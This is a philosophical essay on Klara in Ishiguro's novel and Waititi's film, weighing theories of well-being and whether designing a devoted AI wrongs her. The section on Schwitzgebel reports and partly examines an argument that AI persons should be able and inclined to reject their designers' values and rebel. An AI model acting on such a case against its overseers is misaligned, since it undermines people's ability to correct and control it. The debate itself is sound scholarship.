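Taika Waititi's film, which he wrote with Dahvi Waller, gives Klara a kinder ending than the novel does, but she suffers much more before it. When the Mother tries to return Klara, played by Jenna Ortega, the shop has gone out of business. The Mother then takes her to Morgan's Falls and tries to get rid of her there, but Klara has no lungs and cannot drown. Near the end, Klara finds the smoking machine, which in the film is a harvester, in the barn. She stabs herself in the neck with a screwdriver so that her flammable fluid will burn the barn down. Rick saves her, but losing the fluid seriously damages her memory. Josie recovers. After Josie leaves home, Klara moves to a trailer park for retired robots, where she finds the Manager and her old friends from the shop. Josie visits, and they hold hands in a golden light.

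Waititi's film changes nearly everything about the Yard. In the novel, Klara sits apart from the other AFs, the Manager leaves, and Josie, as far as we know, never comes. The film makes the Mother's cruelty obvious by having her try to drown Klara, and then makes up for it. Ishiguro's Mother never does anything that bad, but nobody makes amends for Klara ending up in the Yard, so the reader has to decide whether she was wronged.

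In the film, Klara also befriends a mechanical scarecrow who doesn't want anyone to melt him down for parts. Rick respects that wish by burning his remains after the harvester destroys him, whereas nobody in the novel asks Klara how she wants to be disposed of.

Critics disagreed about what kind of ending the film has. Brian Eggert (2026), in Deep Focus Review's *Klara and the Sun*, calls it "tragic, scrambled" and finds its lack of closure more frustrating than interesting. SiftPop's *Klara and the Sun (Movie Review)* (2026) is fairly warm about the film, but the reviewer admits he isn't sure what the ending means. Zhang (2026), in *'Klara and the Sun' Review*, likewise doubts that viewers will know what to make of the outcome, and complains that they learn little about the Sun except that Klara worships it.

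Klara's devotion also looks different on screen. Eggert says she behaves like "a self-sacrificing fanatic" who goes to suicidal lengths to please her god. Daily Bruin's *'Klara and the Sun' rises with whimsy, but falls without depth* (2026) also describes her faith as driving her nearly to destroy herself. This is probably partly because Waititi cut the scenes with Josie's father, who in the novel explains the risk and lets Klara decide, so the film shows her alone in a barn with a screwdriver.

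The most common complaint was that jokes had replaced the sadness. The Daily Bruin reviewer objects that the slapstick, such as Klara slipping over in the shop and struggling with stairs, crowds out the novel's "quiet existential sadness". Abdulbaki (2026), in *'Klara and the Sun' Can't Stand the Darkness for Too Long*, thinks the quirkiness almost undermines the dark parts of the story. Cortlyn Kelly (2026), in *Klara and the Sun review*, enjoys the colour and warmth but says Waititi has watered down the novel's morality and left Klara's faith underexplored, even though it is the most human thing in the film.

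Cremona (2026), in *Klara and the Sun review*, blames the film's loss of nuance partly on a rushed second half and partly on the loss of Klara's way of seeing. The novel depends on her observations, which are often shrewd and sometimes badly wrong, and Waititi only partly recreates them. This matters most at the end, where a reader has only Klara's description of the Yard and has to notice what she passes over, while a film audience can see the trailer park for itself. According to The A.V. Club's *Jenna Ortega outshines the rest of Taika Waititi's cloying A.I. riff* (2026), Ortega also plays Klara so expressively that her ability to think and feel never really comes into question.

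In *What It Means to Be Human… When You're Not Human*, Jim Stump (2026), one of the film's few admirers, remembered the novel's junkyard as tragic and dystopian. He found the film's ending markedly different, though he wasn't certain exactly what had happened in it. He took from it that, with Josie absent, Klara has to live with her own loneliness after being made to relieve someone else's. In the novel, Klara never admits to being lonely, and she turns down the yardman's offer of company.

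## Whether Klara's life is good for her

In the Yard, Klara judges her life by how well she served Josie. She might say that whatever is good for Josie is good for her too, and Aristotle's description of a friend as "another self" seems to support her. But my well-being can depend on yours without yours becoming part of mine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out.

Josie's recovery can benefit Klara only through something in Klara's own life, and the main theories of well-being disagree about what that is. Applying them to Klara means assuming that she has experiences, which not every reader does.

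### Satisfaction and false belief

Hedonists believe that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who gave the theory its simplest form, measured a pleasure mainly by how long it lasts and how intense it is.

It's unclear what counts as pleasure for Klara, because she seldom calls anything pleasant. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, finds two accounts of pleasure among the early utilitarians. On the first, all pleasures share a certain feeling. This account is hard to apply to Klara, a robot whose feelings we know only from her reports. On the second, a pleasure is any experience that we like and want to prolong. Klara has many such experiences. She would happily go on watching a sunset or a busy street, and she wants to stay in her spot in the Yard.

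We have to weigh these pleasures against her fear of the bull, her days of weakness in the smoke, the weeks when Josie was dying, and her long worry that the Sun would feel cheated. The worry is gone by the end. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes her as "serenely satisfied" in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025). A hedonist would probably conclude that Klara has had a good life, better than many people's.

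Bentham's version has a strange implication for the Yard, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul in heaven choosing between eighty years as a human being and a life as an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If only duration and intensity matter, some length of oyster life must be better. Klara's time in the Yard is a little like the oyster's life. If she sat there contentedly for long enough, that time would contribute more to her well-being than all her years with Josie, and leaving her there would have been good for her.

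John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this kind of result by adding that some pleasures are better in quality than others. Klara's life would then count as better, since she mostly enjoys observing, understanding and remembering. But if a pleasure is better because it is noble, then something besides pleasantness seems to make it better, and critics have long said that Mill was no longer a hedonist.

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He asked readers to imagine an "experience machine" that could give them any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves them back. They wouldn't remember plugging in, so they would think it was real. If pleasure were all that mattered, they should plug in. Most people don't want to, apparently because they want to do things and not just seem to do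 them.

Klara's contentment rests partly on a false belief about the Sun, but she isn't on an experience machine. She kept Josie company, and Josie got well, though Klara may have imagined her own part in the recovery and the Sun's kindness to her. The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* quotes Nozick's complaint that a machine user has "no actual contact with any deeper reality". Klara is sure she has had such contact, but she is right only if the recovery was a miracle, and otherwise she has had just the comfort of believing it.

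Some philosophers prefer to compare two lives that feel exactly the same. The novel makes this easy because, as far as we know, Klara gets no news of Josie while she is in the Yard. If Josie fell ill again and died in her first term at college, Klara would be sitting in the same spot, just as content, and a hedonist would have to say that Klara's life had gone equally well. That seems wrong, since the thing she cared about most would have failed.

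But we may be letting our pity for Josie affect our judgement of Klara. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object to such comparisons on similar grounds, arguing that moral judgements creep in. A better comparison keeps Josie alive in both versions. In one she is fond of Klara, and in the other she finds Klara tiresome and hides it well. The first life still seems better for Klara, though the difference is smaller than when Josie died.

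Surveys have also weakened Nozick's argument. In one by Dan Weijers, 84 per cent of people were against plugging in. But when Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already on a machine, only 13 per cent chose to leave it for reality. Some of the resistance to the machine therefore seems to be a preference for the life one already has. Hedonism is still a serious theory, and it is one of the most favourable to the people who put Klara in the Yard.

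### Getting what she was made to want

On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The desire only has to come true, "whether or not the person knows", as *The Elements of Well-Being* puts it. Josie's good health can therefore benefit Klara even if nobody tells her.

By this standard Klara does extremely well, since few people get so much of what they most want. Stenseke thinks she achieves her deepest wish, to matter in Josie's life and be a good friend to her. She also wants Josie to live, and Josie does. She fails to end Pollution, but she wanted that mainly for Josie's sake.

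One difficulty with judging Klara's life by whether she gets what she wants is that we want many things that have little to do with our own lives. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger, hoping that she would recover from an illness, and never hearing of her again. If she recovers, it is hard to believe that his life has gone any better. Klara's wish for Josie is much more central to her life than that. Still, if Josie becomes a judge at fifty, it would be odd to say that Klara's life in the dump has improved.

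It may also matter that a company gave Klara the desire and then sold her to someone who could satisfy it. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but makes anyone who starts taking it wake up every morning with a strong desire for it. The drug is free and always available. An addict could satisfy a strong desire every day, but that gives no one a good reason to become an addict. So creating a desire and then satisfying it doesn't always do someone good.

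Klara's case differs from the addict's in two ways. She enjoys Josie's company, whereas the addict only avoids suffering. Parfit's reader also has a life before the drug and would rather not become an addict, while there was no earlier Klara with other plans. Some desire theorists explain why the addict is badly off by giving priority to what people want for their lives as a whole. But Klara would surely choose a life with Josie if asked.

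But she would be choosing without much idea of the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what either life would be like, and he decides to stay. He may be right to stay, but his choice is weak evidence of that. Klara has known a shop, a house and a scrapyard, and in the first two everyone expected her to be somebody's AF.

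Cases like the monk's lead some philosophers to ask what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. A fully informed Klara would know that the Sun is a star, that destroying one machine would make no difference, and that she would end up in the Yard. She would almost certainly have kept her fluid, unless Josie's recovery really was a miracle. She might have asked to stay in the Utility Room, or asked Josie to visit. She would be much less likely to stop putting Josie first, because that is how she is made, and learning these facts wouldn't change it.

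Should we then accept that serving Josie is best for Klara? The philosopher John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some people think this is the best life for her if she truly wants it, and others can't believe that. Klara's aim is far more worthwhile than counting grass, but a desire theorist can't appeal to this difference, because desire theories don't take the worth of an aim into account.

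A desire theorist also can't say that Klara would benefit from something merely because a better-informed Klara would want it. As the encyclopedia explains, she has to actually want it, or there is no desire to satisfy. So on this theory, freedom would benefit Klara as she is only as a means to something she does want. Schwitzgebel imagines telling her that she matters as much as Josie and should have desires of her own, and he thinks the advice "would resonate with nothing in her".

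### Whether her wants have shrunk

Many philosophers are suspicious of contentment in poor circumstances, because people often stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks this only because he can't have the grapes, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him, even though he loses nothing if we go only by what he wants. Elster calls wants of this kind adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* adds that, on Elster's account, people's wants change unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach.

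Klara never wanted independence, so her devotion didn't come from giving up on it, the way the fox gave up on the grapes. The fox would probably eat the grapes if someone brought him a ladder, but if someone offered Klara a flat of her own in the city, she would probably still want to be near Josie.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have a broader worry than sour grapes. According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, an article about young people who turned down higher education, they are more concerned with self-abnegation, in which deprived people learn to deny themselves. That sounds more like Klara. But a woman who has learned to eat last and says she isn't hungry is still underfed. She wants less food but needs as much as before, so a doctor could show that she is worse off than she says.

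Such a need is harder to find in Klara, who has all the sunlight she can use. The best candidate is her curiosity, since she has little to observe in the Yard except broken machines. She fills the time with her memories, but these are fixed in number and have started to blur. So even if she has no hidden wish for freedom, she has lost something she always enjoyed.

One of Klara's later preferences could be a case of sour grapes. She decides that she no longer belongs in Josie's bedroom just when there is no longer room for her. Her refusal to move nearer the other AFs in the Yard is different, because the yardman has offered to take her and she could accept.

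Adapting isn't always a mistake, either. A runner with ruined knees who comes to love swimming has done something sensible. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational, and that we can tell the good ones from the bad by how the person appraises them. Klara would approve of her wish to serve Josie. But she would be judging the wish by values that came with it, so her approval is weaker evidence than that of the swimmer, who remembers what running was like.

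### The goods she has and lacks

Objective-list theorists think that certain things are good for us, and not only because we enjoy or want them. Their verdict on Klara's life depends largely on which things they list. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Klara would do well on all five, at least until she leaves the house. Other lists include knowledge and freedom, where her record is more mixed.

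Klara's friendship with Josie is real but unequal. Josie confides in her and goes to some trouble for her, but only Josie can end the friendship, and in effect she does. Klara understands people remarkably well for someone with so little experience, though she is wrong about the Sun and nobody tells her what usually happens to AFs. She has also kept a sick girl from loneliness for years, which is an achievement, and an enormous one if she brought about the girl's recovery as well.

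Klara does worst on freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the idea of including autonomy, "the informed and reflective living of one's own life for oneself", in a list of what makes a life good. Klara is as reflective as anyone in the novel, but she is badly informed and hardly lives for herself.

Some philosophers think that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total good. A hedonist may see no decline in Klara's life, because she seems calmer in the Yard than she was when Josie was ill. But an objective list theorist would see a fairly good life that ends badly, because she has lost her friend and her household, has much less to learn about, and can't walk.

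People often object that objective list theories are elitist, since they imply that something can be good for you even if you neither want it nor like it. Why should Klara be worse off for lacking a freedom she would never use? One answer is a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit us only when we want or enjoy them. Friendship and knowledge would then be good for Klara, but freedom wouldn't. Some versions also count what she would want if she were better informed, but information alone probably wouldn't make her want independence.

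The American philosopher Stephen Darwall suggests another approach, on which what is good for someone is what we ought to want for her, for her own sake, if we care about her. It is hard to imagine anyone who cared about Klara wanting the Yard for her when she could have had a window on a busy street. It is less clear that they should want her to be independent. A friend might want that, but might also worry about pushing Klara into a life the friend would enjoy more than she would.

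### The good of an Artificial Friend

Perfectionists explain what belongs on the list by appealing to the kind of being someone is. On this view, knowledge is good for humans because acquiring it is part of human nature, and a life goes well when it fully develops that nature. Aristotle similarly argued that the good for a being depends on its function, or characteristic activity, which for humans is reasoning.

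Philosophers have never agreed on the human function, but Klara is sold to be a child's companion, and she is about as good at it as an AF could be. Schwitzgebel, who thinks nobody should build a being like her, concedes that from one perfectionist perspective "she beautifully fulfills her telos", or purpose.

Fulfilling her function isn't necessarily good for Klara. The encyclopedia makes this objection to Aristotle: someone may be a fine example of humanity without doing what is best for themselves. The objection is stronger when a manufacturer has chosen the function. Sharpening a knife makes it a better knife but doesn't benefit the knife. Schwitzgebel imagines a being with a mind like ours that exists only to test the temperature of a can of soda and destroys itself in the process. If flourishing meant fulfilling one's assigned function, that being would flourish for a few seconds and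 its life would be a complete success.

A better version of perfectionism would judge Klara's life by what she can do rather than by what she is for. She can reason, learn, sympathise and make plans. She puts these abilities to good use in her years with Josie, and uses nearly all of them at once on the trip to the barn, but they go to waste in the Yard. On this version, we learn little about her good from her makers' intentions, and the same facts count against the Yard whether she was built for a child or for a laboratory.

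This leaves open which abilities belong to her nature. Putting Josie first is as basic to Klara as reasoning is. If it is part of her nature, perfecting that nature might mean becoming even more devoted. But if we treat it as a limitation, we seem to be measuring her against human beings. Most philosophers think that one theory of well-being fits everyone whose life can go well or badly, but a few would allow a separate one for non-humans. Klara is a hard case for both groups because her mind is like a human's but her priorities are very different.

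### Whether her contentment is her own

L. W. Sumner, who distinguished the two accounts of pleasure, later proposed a theory that seems especially relevant to Klara. In a 1996 book, he argued that well-being is authentic happiness. In *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, Thomas Søbirk Petersen (2008) explains that this requires someone to experience their life as satisfying, not to be mistaken about the parts of it that matter to them, and to have values that are their own.

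Klara probably meets Sumner's information requirement, even though she is wrong about the Sun. On Sumner's view, people know enough if learning more wouldn't change how they evaluate their lives. Suppose the Manager had explained to Klara that the Sun is a ball of gas. Klara would have lost a protector, and that would have hurt. But she could still have said that Josie was well and hadn't been lonely, so she would probably still have judged her life a good one.

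Petersen raises a problem for this requirement that also applies to Klara. A man points a gun at your head and counts to ten, and you are terrified, but the gun is a toy. Since your terror depends on a false belief, Petersen argues, Sumner can't say that you were badly off during those ten seconds. Klara is afraid for years that the Sun will punish Josie and Rick for drifting apart. That fear surely made her life worse, even though it depended on a false belief. So mistaken feelings probably count for something, in which case some of her mistaken comfort should count too.

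Klara has more trouble meeting the autonomy requirement. Sumner introduced it because people such as the "hopeless beggar" and the "dominated housewife" may report being satisfied with very little. He thought we should be wary of such reports because these people "have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". That describes Klara's devotion well, though not her curiosity about the street or her preference for Josie over other children. On this theory, her happiness doesn't establish that her life is good for her.

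But Sumner doesn't demand autonomy of everyone. Small children and animals can't form their own values, and for them it is enough to find life agreeable. If Klara is able to question her values and nobody ever gave her the chance, her contentment is suspect. If her makers left out that ability, she is more like a contented dog, and her life counts as a good one. The second result is uncomfortable because a company could improve its robots' well-being, by this standard, by making them less able to think for themselves.

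### Three Klaras

It seems natural to wish that Klara wanted more for herself. To see whether that would be good for her, we can compare her with two imagined Artificial Friends who do want more for themselves. All three do the same things for Josie, and Josie recovers in each case.

The first Klara is the one in the novel. The second, a frustrated Klara, also wants to see the city again, hear from Josie, and keep a home of her own. The family leaves her in the same Yard, unable to walk, and she gets none of these things. The third, a free Klara, has the same wishes and can act on them. When Josie goes to college, this Klara moves to a room above a busy street, and Josie sometimes visits her.

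A desire theorist might compare the three Klaras by adding the strengths of the desires that are fulfilled and subtracting the strengths of those that are frustrated. If the wish for Josie's good has a strength of 10 and the wish for sunlight has a strength of 2, the Klara of the novel scores 12, because both come true. The other two Klaras also have three personal wishes, each with a strength of 3. The frustrated Klara fulfills none of these and scores 12 − 9 = 3, while the free Klara fulfills them all and scores 12 + 9 = 21. Whether the same extra desires help or harm her depends on what she can do about them.

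The result changes if failed desires count as zero rather than as a loss. The frustrated Klara then scores 12, the same as the Klara of the novel. That is hard to accept if the frustrated Klara spends her days wishing she were somewhere else. If we counted only the share of desires that come true, the Klara of the novel would tie with the free Klara at 100 per cent. A manufacturer could then give any being a perfect life by making it want only one thing that is easy to get.

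| Theory | Ranking, best life first |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | Probably free, then novel, then frustrated |
| Desire theory, subtracting for failed desires | Free, novel, frustrated |
| Objective list that includes freedom and pleasure | Free, novel, frustrated |
| Perfectionism based on an AF's function | Novel first, since the others have aims that compete with service |
| Perfectionism based on abilities | Free first; the other two are close |
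| Authentic happiness | Free, novel, frustrated |

Of the theories of well-being, hedonism makes it least certain that the free Klara has the better life. She could be lonely in her room or take Josie's cancelled visits badly, and a hedonist would have to count every bad evening against her life. The Klara of the novel is safe from most of these disappointments. Freedom usually makes people happier, but a sufficiently unlucky free Klara would be worse off than the Klara in the Yard.

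The frustrated Klara ranks last on authentic happiness because her unhappiness is authentic. She understands her situation better than the novel's Klara does, her values are more her own, and she is right that her life is going badly. The novel's Klara has a happiness that may count for little or nothing because it isn't fully hers, but that is still better than being authentically miserable.

Schwitzgebel would disagree with some of this. He asks readers to imagine a being that doesn't appreciate its own worth, then to add that appreciation while changing as little else as possible, and he thinks this makes the world better. But he tells us to ignore any distress that follows, and the frustrated Klara has to live with it. An improvement can be good in itself and still leave someone worse off overall, as when a patient learns the truth about an untreatable illness. Klara might also accept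 that she matters as much as Josie and still want very little, not even a room above a street.

So it would be cruel to give Klara personal ambitions and then leave her in the Yard. This doesn't make the Klara of the novel the best of the three, or show that her makers did right by her. Her contentment protects her from a bad situation, and taking it away helps only if the situation changes too. On most of these theories, a visit from Josie and a view of a street would do her good even if her desires stayed the same.

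## Whether it was wrong to design Klara to be devoted

Even if Klara's life was good for her, her makers may have wronged her by deciding what she would want. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone may decide that for another person. Most have argued about robot nannies, butlers and launderers, but Schwitzgebel starts with Klara.

### An atrocity with a happy victim

Schwitzgebel begins with Klara in the Yard. He grants that she is happy, that nobody is worse off because she exists, and that several people are better off. He still thinks nobody should build beings like her, because her makers gave her a mind clever enough to understand that she matters as much as anyone else, but not the feelings that would lead her to value herself accordingly. He calls this "a beautiful, pleasant atrocity" and describes Klara as a slave so deeply chained that she can't even want to be free. He thinks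 she fails in her duties to herself, but he blames her makers entirely for this.

His formal argument is about artificial minds in general. An AI system is *safe* if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and *aligned* if its goals match human goals. He then argues as follows:

1. Safe and aligned AI systems can't reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI system with moral standing like a human's should be able to do so.
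3. Therefore, no AI system with such standing should be safe and aligned.

The first premise follows from the definitions, if we read them fairly strictly. The second is a moral claim based on the Self-Respect Design Policy in Schwitzgebel and Garza's *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). Under this policy, anyone who makes an AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human should give it a proper appreciation of its own value and moral status.

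Klara is an awkward example of a safe machine because she wrecks someone else's property, though Schwitzgebel dismisses this as minor vandalism. He is concerned instead that she never breaks a rule for her own sake.

Klara may also have the ability that the first premise denies her. She refused the girl with the spiky hair, and nothing in the novel proves that she couldn't have refused the Mother. Schwitzgebel anticipates this and offers a weaker version of the premise, in which safe and aligned systems lack only the tendency to question their designers' values and the inclination to rebel. This covers someone who could refuse but practically never would. To keep the argument valid, he has to strengthen the second premise so that any being with humanlike standing should have that tendency and inclination, and not only the ability.

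Klara questions some of her beliefs about the Sun, but she never asks whether Josie should always come first, so the revised argument still applies to her.

The stronger second premise is harder to accept, though, because plenty of meek people never rebel against anyone, and we don't think their parents did wrong by having them. Schwitzgebel could reply that those parents left room for their children to turn out differently. He allows that a child may grow up to share most of her parents' values, as long as nobody guarantees it in advance. If so, the objection is to how little chance Klara's makers left of her being anything but devoted, not to her devotion itself.

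Schwitzgebel released the paper as a draft on 30 May 2025. In April 2026 Schwitzgebel's website still listed it as a draft, with no later version.

### Whether self-respect is good in itself

Klara might well have been less happy with more self-respect, so the argument depends on self-respect being good in itself. Schwitzgebel, who uses "self-respect" to mean recognising one's own moral worth, gives three arguments that it is.

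The first is his thought experiment about adding self-respect to a being that lacks it. He also considers the reverse case, where taking self-respect away from someone seems to make the world worse. He admits that anyone who doesn't share these intuitions has no reason to be persuaded. Rick, for example, stands up to the lifted boys at the interaction meeting. If he woke up one morning as kind as ever but convinced that his own wishes didn't count, his mother would be right to be alarmed. But she would be alarmed partly because he had changed, whereas Klara never had any self-respect to lose.

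The second argument starts from the premise, which almost everyone accepts, that it is good to recognise other people's worth. Someone who respects everybody except one race or sex has a serious moral fault. It would be odd if we ought to respect everyone except ourselves. Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine seeing a train full of passengers in a mirror without realising that we are one of them. Recognising ourselves gives us no reason to think less of that passenger.

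This suits Klara very well. She finds a charitable explanation for why the boys want to throw her around. If she saw an unfamiliar AF alone in a scrapyard, she would surely wonder whether it was lonely and what had happened to its child.

However, the argument doesn't account for one difference between ourselves and other people. I may give up my own seat on the train, but not yours. Someone who always stands so that others can sit may still know that she has as much right to a seat as they do.

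*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) describes the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who is so devoted to serving her husband that she buys the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. We might call her generous if she knows that her own preferences matter as much as his and sets them aside out of love, but something has gone wrong if it never occurs to her that they matter.

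Klara seems closer to the second wife, because she leaves Josie's bedroom as though she had never had any claim to be there, rather than as a favour to Josie's guests.

Schwitzgebel's third argument is that most of the main alternatives to classical utilitarianism already value self-respect. Immanuel Kant's ethics forbids people to treat themselves as mere means. The monotheistic religions teach that each person is God's creation, and Aristotle counted proper pride as a virtue, midway between vanity and excessive humility. These traditions give the idea respectable support, but they don't all condemn Klara. A Christian could point out that the Church has made saints of people who thought very little of themselves.

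The train example is the most persuasive of the three, but it shows only that Klara should recognise her own worth, not how often she should act on it.

### The soldier and the fluid

Schwitzgebel tries to draw that line with the example of a soldier. It is probably admirable for a soldier to throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades or a child. But it would be a mistake to give his life to save a child's left hand, or to spare a comrade a 5 per cent risk of death. A fully safe and aligned soldier would have to be ready to do all of these.

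The 5 per cent case comes from Schwitzgebel's earlier work with Garza. They imagine platoons of human and artificial soldiers who are equally intelligent, funny and attached to the people waiting for them at home. The artificial soldiers will throw themselves in front of a truck that has a 5 per cent chance of killing a human comrade, and they are proud to do so. If all the soldiers' lives count equally, this is a terrible policy, because on average twenty artificial soldiers would die for every human they saved.

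As a rough rule, a sacrifice between equals is reasonable if *p*, the amount by which it lowers someone else's risk of death, is at least as large as *q*, the risk that it kills the person who acts. A soldier who smothers a grenade that would certainly have killed one child just meets this standard, because *p* and *q* are both 1. In the case of the truck, *p* is 0.05 and *q* is 1.

As in the grenade case, it is reasonable for Klara to give up fluid to help a gravely ill girl. The novel gives no figures, but suppose Klara thinks the Sun's help will cut Josie's risk of dying by 50 percentage points (*p* = 0.5) and losing the fluid has a 20 per cent chance of destroying her own mind (*q* = 0.2). She could be much less optimistic about the Sun and still be acting reasonably.

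Unless the Sun really does make bargains, the probability *p* that Klara's sacrifice would save Josie was zero. But a man who dives into a river to save what he thinks is a drowning child doesn't lack self-respect if it turns out to be a log. Klara was similarly mistaken about the Sun, but she didn't undervalue herself. Even when she later offered to give all her fluid, she was offering roughly her life for Josie's, which we would admire in a human being.

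So if Klara has a fault, it must be her readiness to do the same for much less. Schwitzgebel says that she would gladly have given her life for even a modest improvement in Josie's life. That is plausible, but the novel doesn't quite show whether she would, because Klara takes her greatest risks when Josie's life is in danger.

The best evidence that it was wrong to design Klara to be devoted is that she agreed to continue Josie, which might have ended Klara's own existence when it was too late to save Josie. The Mother said she couldn't survive otherwise. If Klara took this literally, she might still have been giving up her own life to save the Mother's, but she never asks whether it is true.

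One could object that loving parents are just as reckless. Some would step in front of that truck to spare their own child even a 5 per cent risk. A mother who valued her daughter's life at twenty times her own would just meet the standard. We might think she was going too far, but we wouldn't usually say she had no self-respect. Since Ishiguro gave Klara a parent's concern for a child, perhaps we should judge her as we would a parent.

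That is a fair defence of Klara, but it doesn't help her makers much. Nobody gave the mother her feelings in order to sell her to the child. The makers are also responsible for what Klara was ready to do, as well as what she did, because they designed that readiness and sold it to strangers. A company that trained dogs to jump off a roof on command would have done wrong even if no customer ever gave the command.

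### The case for making someone who loves to serve

The best-known defence of making beings like Klara is Steve Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007). Petersen accepts that it is wrong to enslave any person, whatever they are made of. But he thinks slavery means forcing people to work against their will, so someone who has wanted the work from the beginning isn't a slave. He doesn't defend changing the wishes of a person who already exists.

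Petersen compares such servants to retrievers, which humans have bred to love fetching. Nobody wrongs a retriever by throwing it a stick, and it would be unkind never to throw one. Petersen doesn't see why throwing the stick would become wrong if the dog became as intelligent as a person but still loved fetching. People might find fetching dull, but only because evolution gave them other tastes.

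He also has an answer for followers of Kant. Kant thought it wrong to treat a person merely as a means to somebody else's ends. Customers use a shopkeeper to get their groceries, but she has her own reasons for selling to them, so they don't treat her merely as a means. In the same way, Josie uses Klara for company, but Klara also wants to be good company.

In *Designing People to Serve*, a chapter published four years later, Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which has a row of buttons and can make a person to almost any specification. One button makes someone much like us. Others make someone who dislikes tobacco, loves mathematics, or longs to cure cancer. Further along are buttons for someone who loves making people happy and for someone who loves looking after your children in particular. Most of us want to stop somewhere in the row, but Petersen thinks it is very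 hard to find a principled reason for stopping.

Petersen also argues that evolution might one day produce people who loved helping others above all else. Nobody would say that they were less free than we are, or that their parents had wronged them. If the machine then made an exact copy of one of them, it would be strange to call the copy a slave. This argument is strong when applied to Klara. If a girl were born with Klara's temperament and became a children's nurse, people would probably admire her. It isn't obvious why giving Klara the same character in a factory would be an atrocity.

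Utilitarians can make a simpler case. Klara enjoys her life and makes Josie's better, so if total happiness is what matters, a company that builds a million Klaras has done a great deal of good. Caring for children is also worthwhile, and Petersen notes that many human nannies find it fulfilling. This makes his defence easier to accept for Klara than for a robot that longs to do laundry.

Even if Petersen is right about the design, the people in the novel don't meet his conditions. He is strongly inclined to say that nobody can own a person, so he couldn't approve of the shop that sells Klara. He would let a robot servant leave if it changed its mind. He thinks it wrong to design someone to crave dangerous tasks. Klara doesn't crave danger, but she will accept almost any for Josie, which puts her close to that limit. He also thinks we would still have duties to our servants after we stopped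 needing them. If people gave up wearing clothes, he says, we should find the laundry robots some unnecessarily dirty laundry. By that standard, somebody should have looked for another lonely child for Klara when Josie grew up.

Petersen isn't entirely sure of his own view. He sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy" about pressing the buttons, though he doesn't trust the feeling without an argument. He also warns that anyone who could make such servants would have a powerful incentive to decide that making them was permissible.

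### A dishwasher, a probe and a missing childhood

Petersen compares his robot servants to people who are happy in humble jobs. Schwitzgebel answers with the example of Cam, a custodian who has tidied the student cafeteria at his old university since he graduated in the 1980s. Cam likes the work, chats with the professors, reads in the evenings, and rides a motorcycle in the desert on weekends. The job suits his own interests, so he doesn't lack self-respect. A robot who chose the same life for the same reasons would be fine too, but it wouldn't be safe or aligned, because it would leave if conditions became bad and wouldn't hand over its motorcycle just because a human wanted it.

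Unlike Cam, Klara doesn't insist on her own pleasures, such as the sunset, and nobody in the novel suggests that she could leave. But she is less servile than the butler robot in Schwitzgebel and Garza, who adopts his owner's political views and would burn off his own legs to make his owner smile. Klara pursues Josie's good, which isn't always what Josie wants, and she forms her own opinions about everyone in the house.

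They do make one point about the butler that applies to Klara. He would have to reorganise all his desires if his owner died, whereas his owner could mourn the butler's death and carry on. When Josie leaves for college, her plans don't depend on Klara, but Klara has nothing left to do except sort her memories.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's answer to the argument about exact copies is more important. They describe Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to love science so much that, as soon as it wakes, it joyfully dives into the Sun on a three-day suicide mission. A second probe grows up in a robot family, goes to school, considers other ways of living and eventually chooses the same mission. By then it may be physically and psychologically identical to the first, apart from its memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that only the second probe fully owns its choice. They propose a Value-Openness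 Design Policy, which says that anyone who makes an AI with a humanlike ability to reflect on its values should also give it enough time and experience to explore them and perhaps change them.

This exposes a gap in the comparison between Klara and the nurse. The nurse had a childhood, met people who lived differently, and might have become a vet or a bus driver. If a machine made a copy of her as a baby, the copy would have the same chances, so Petersen is right that coming from a machine makes no difference. But his argument doesn't show that a maker may create someone who has no childhood.

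Klara's time in the shop is the closest she comes to a childhood, and her only teacher there is the woman whose job is to sell her. She can choose between children, but she never gets to find out whether she would like to do something else.

If Klara had had a free childhood, and had travelled, studied and worked in a library, she might still have wanted to look after a sick girl. We would then have much less reason to object to her devotion, even if she behaved exactly as she does in the novel.

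Schwitzgebel admits that a world full of delighted AI servants would probably be good by utilitarian standards, and says that he and utilitarians will have to disagree. He asks everyone else to consider the larger picture, which he thinks is morally equivalent to a master race served by self-abnegating slaves. He says that anyone whose moral theory can't condemn that should change the theory.

Petersen could fairly object that this assumes what Schwitzgebel needs to prove. Much of our horror at slavery comes from the whippings, the separated families and the people who longed to escape. Klara suffers none of this, except that she loses Rosa, her friend in the shop. The comparison is much stronger when it comes to her being sold and being unable to leave.

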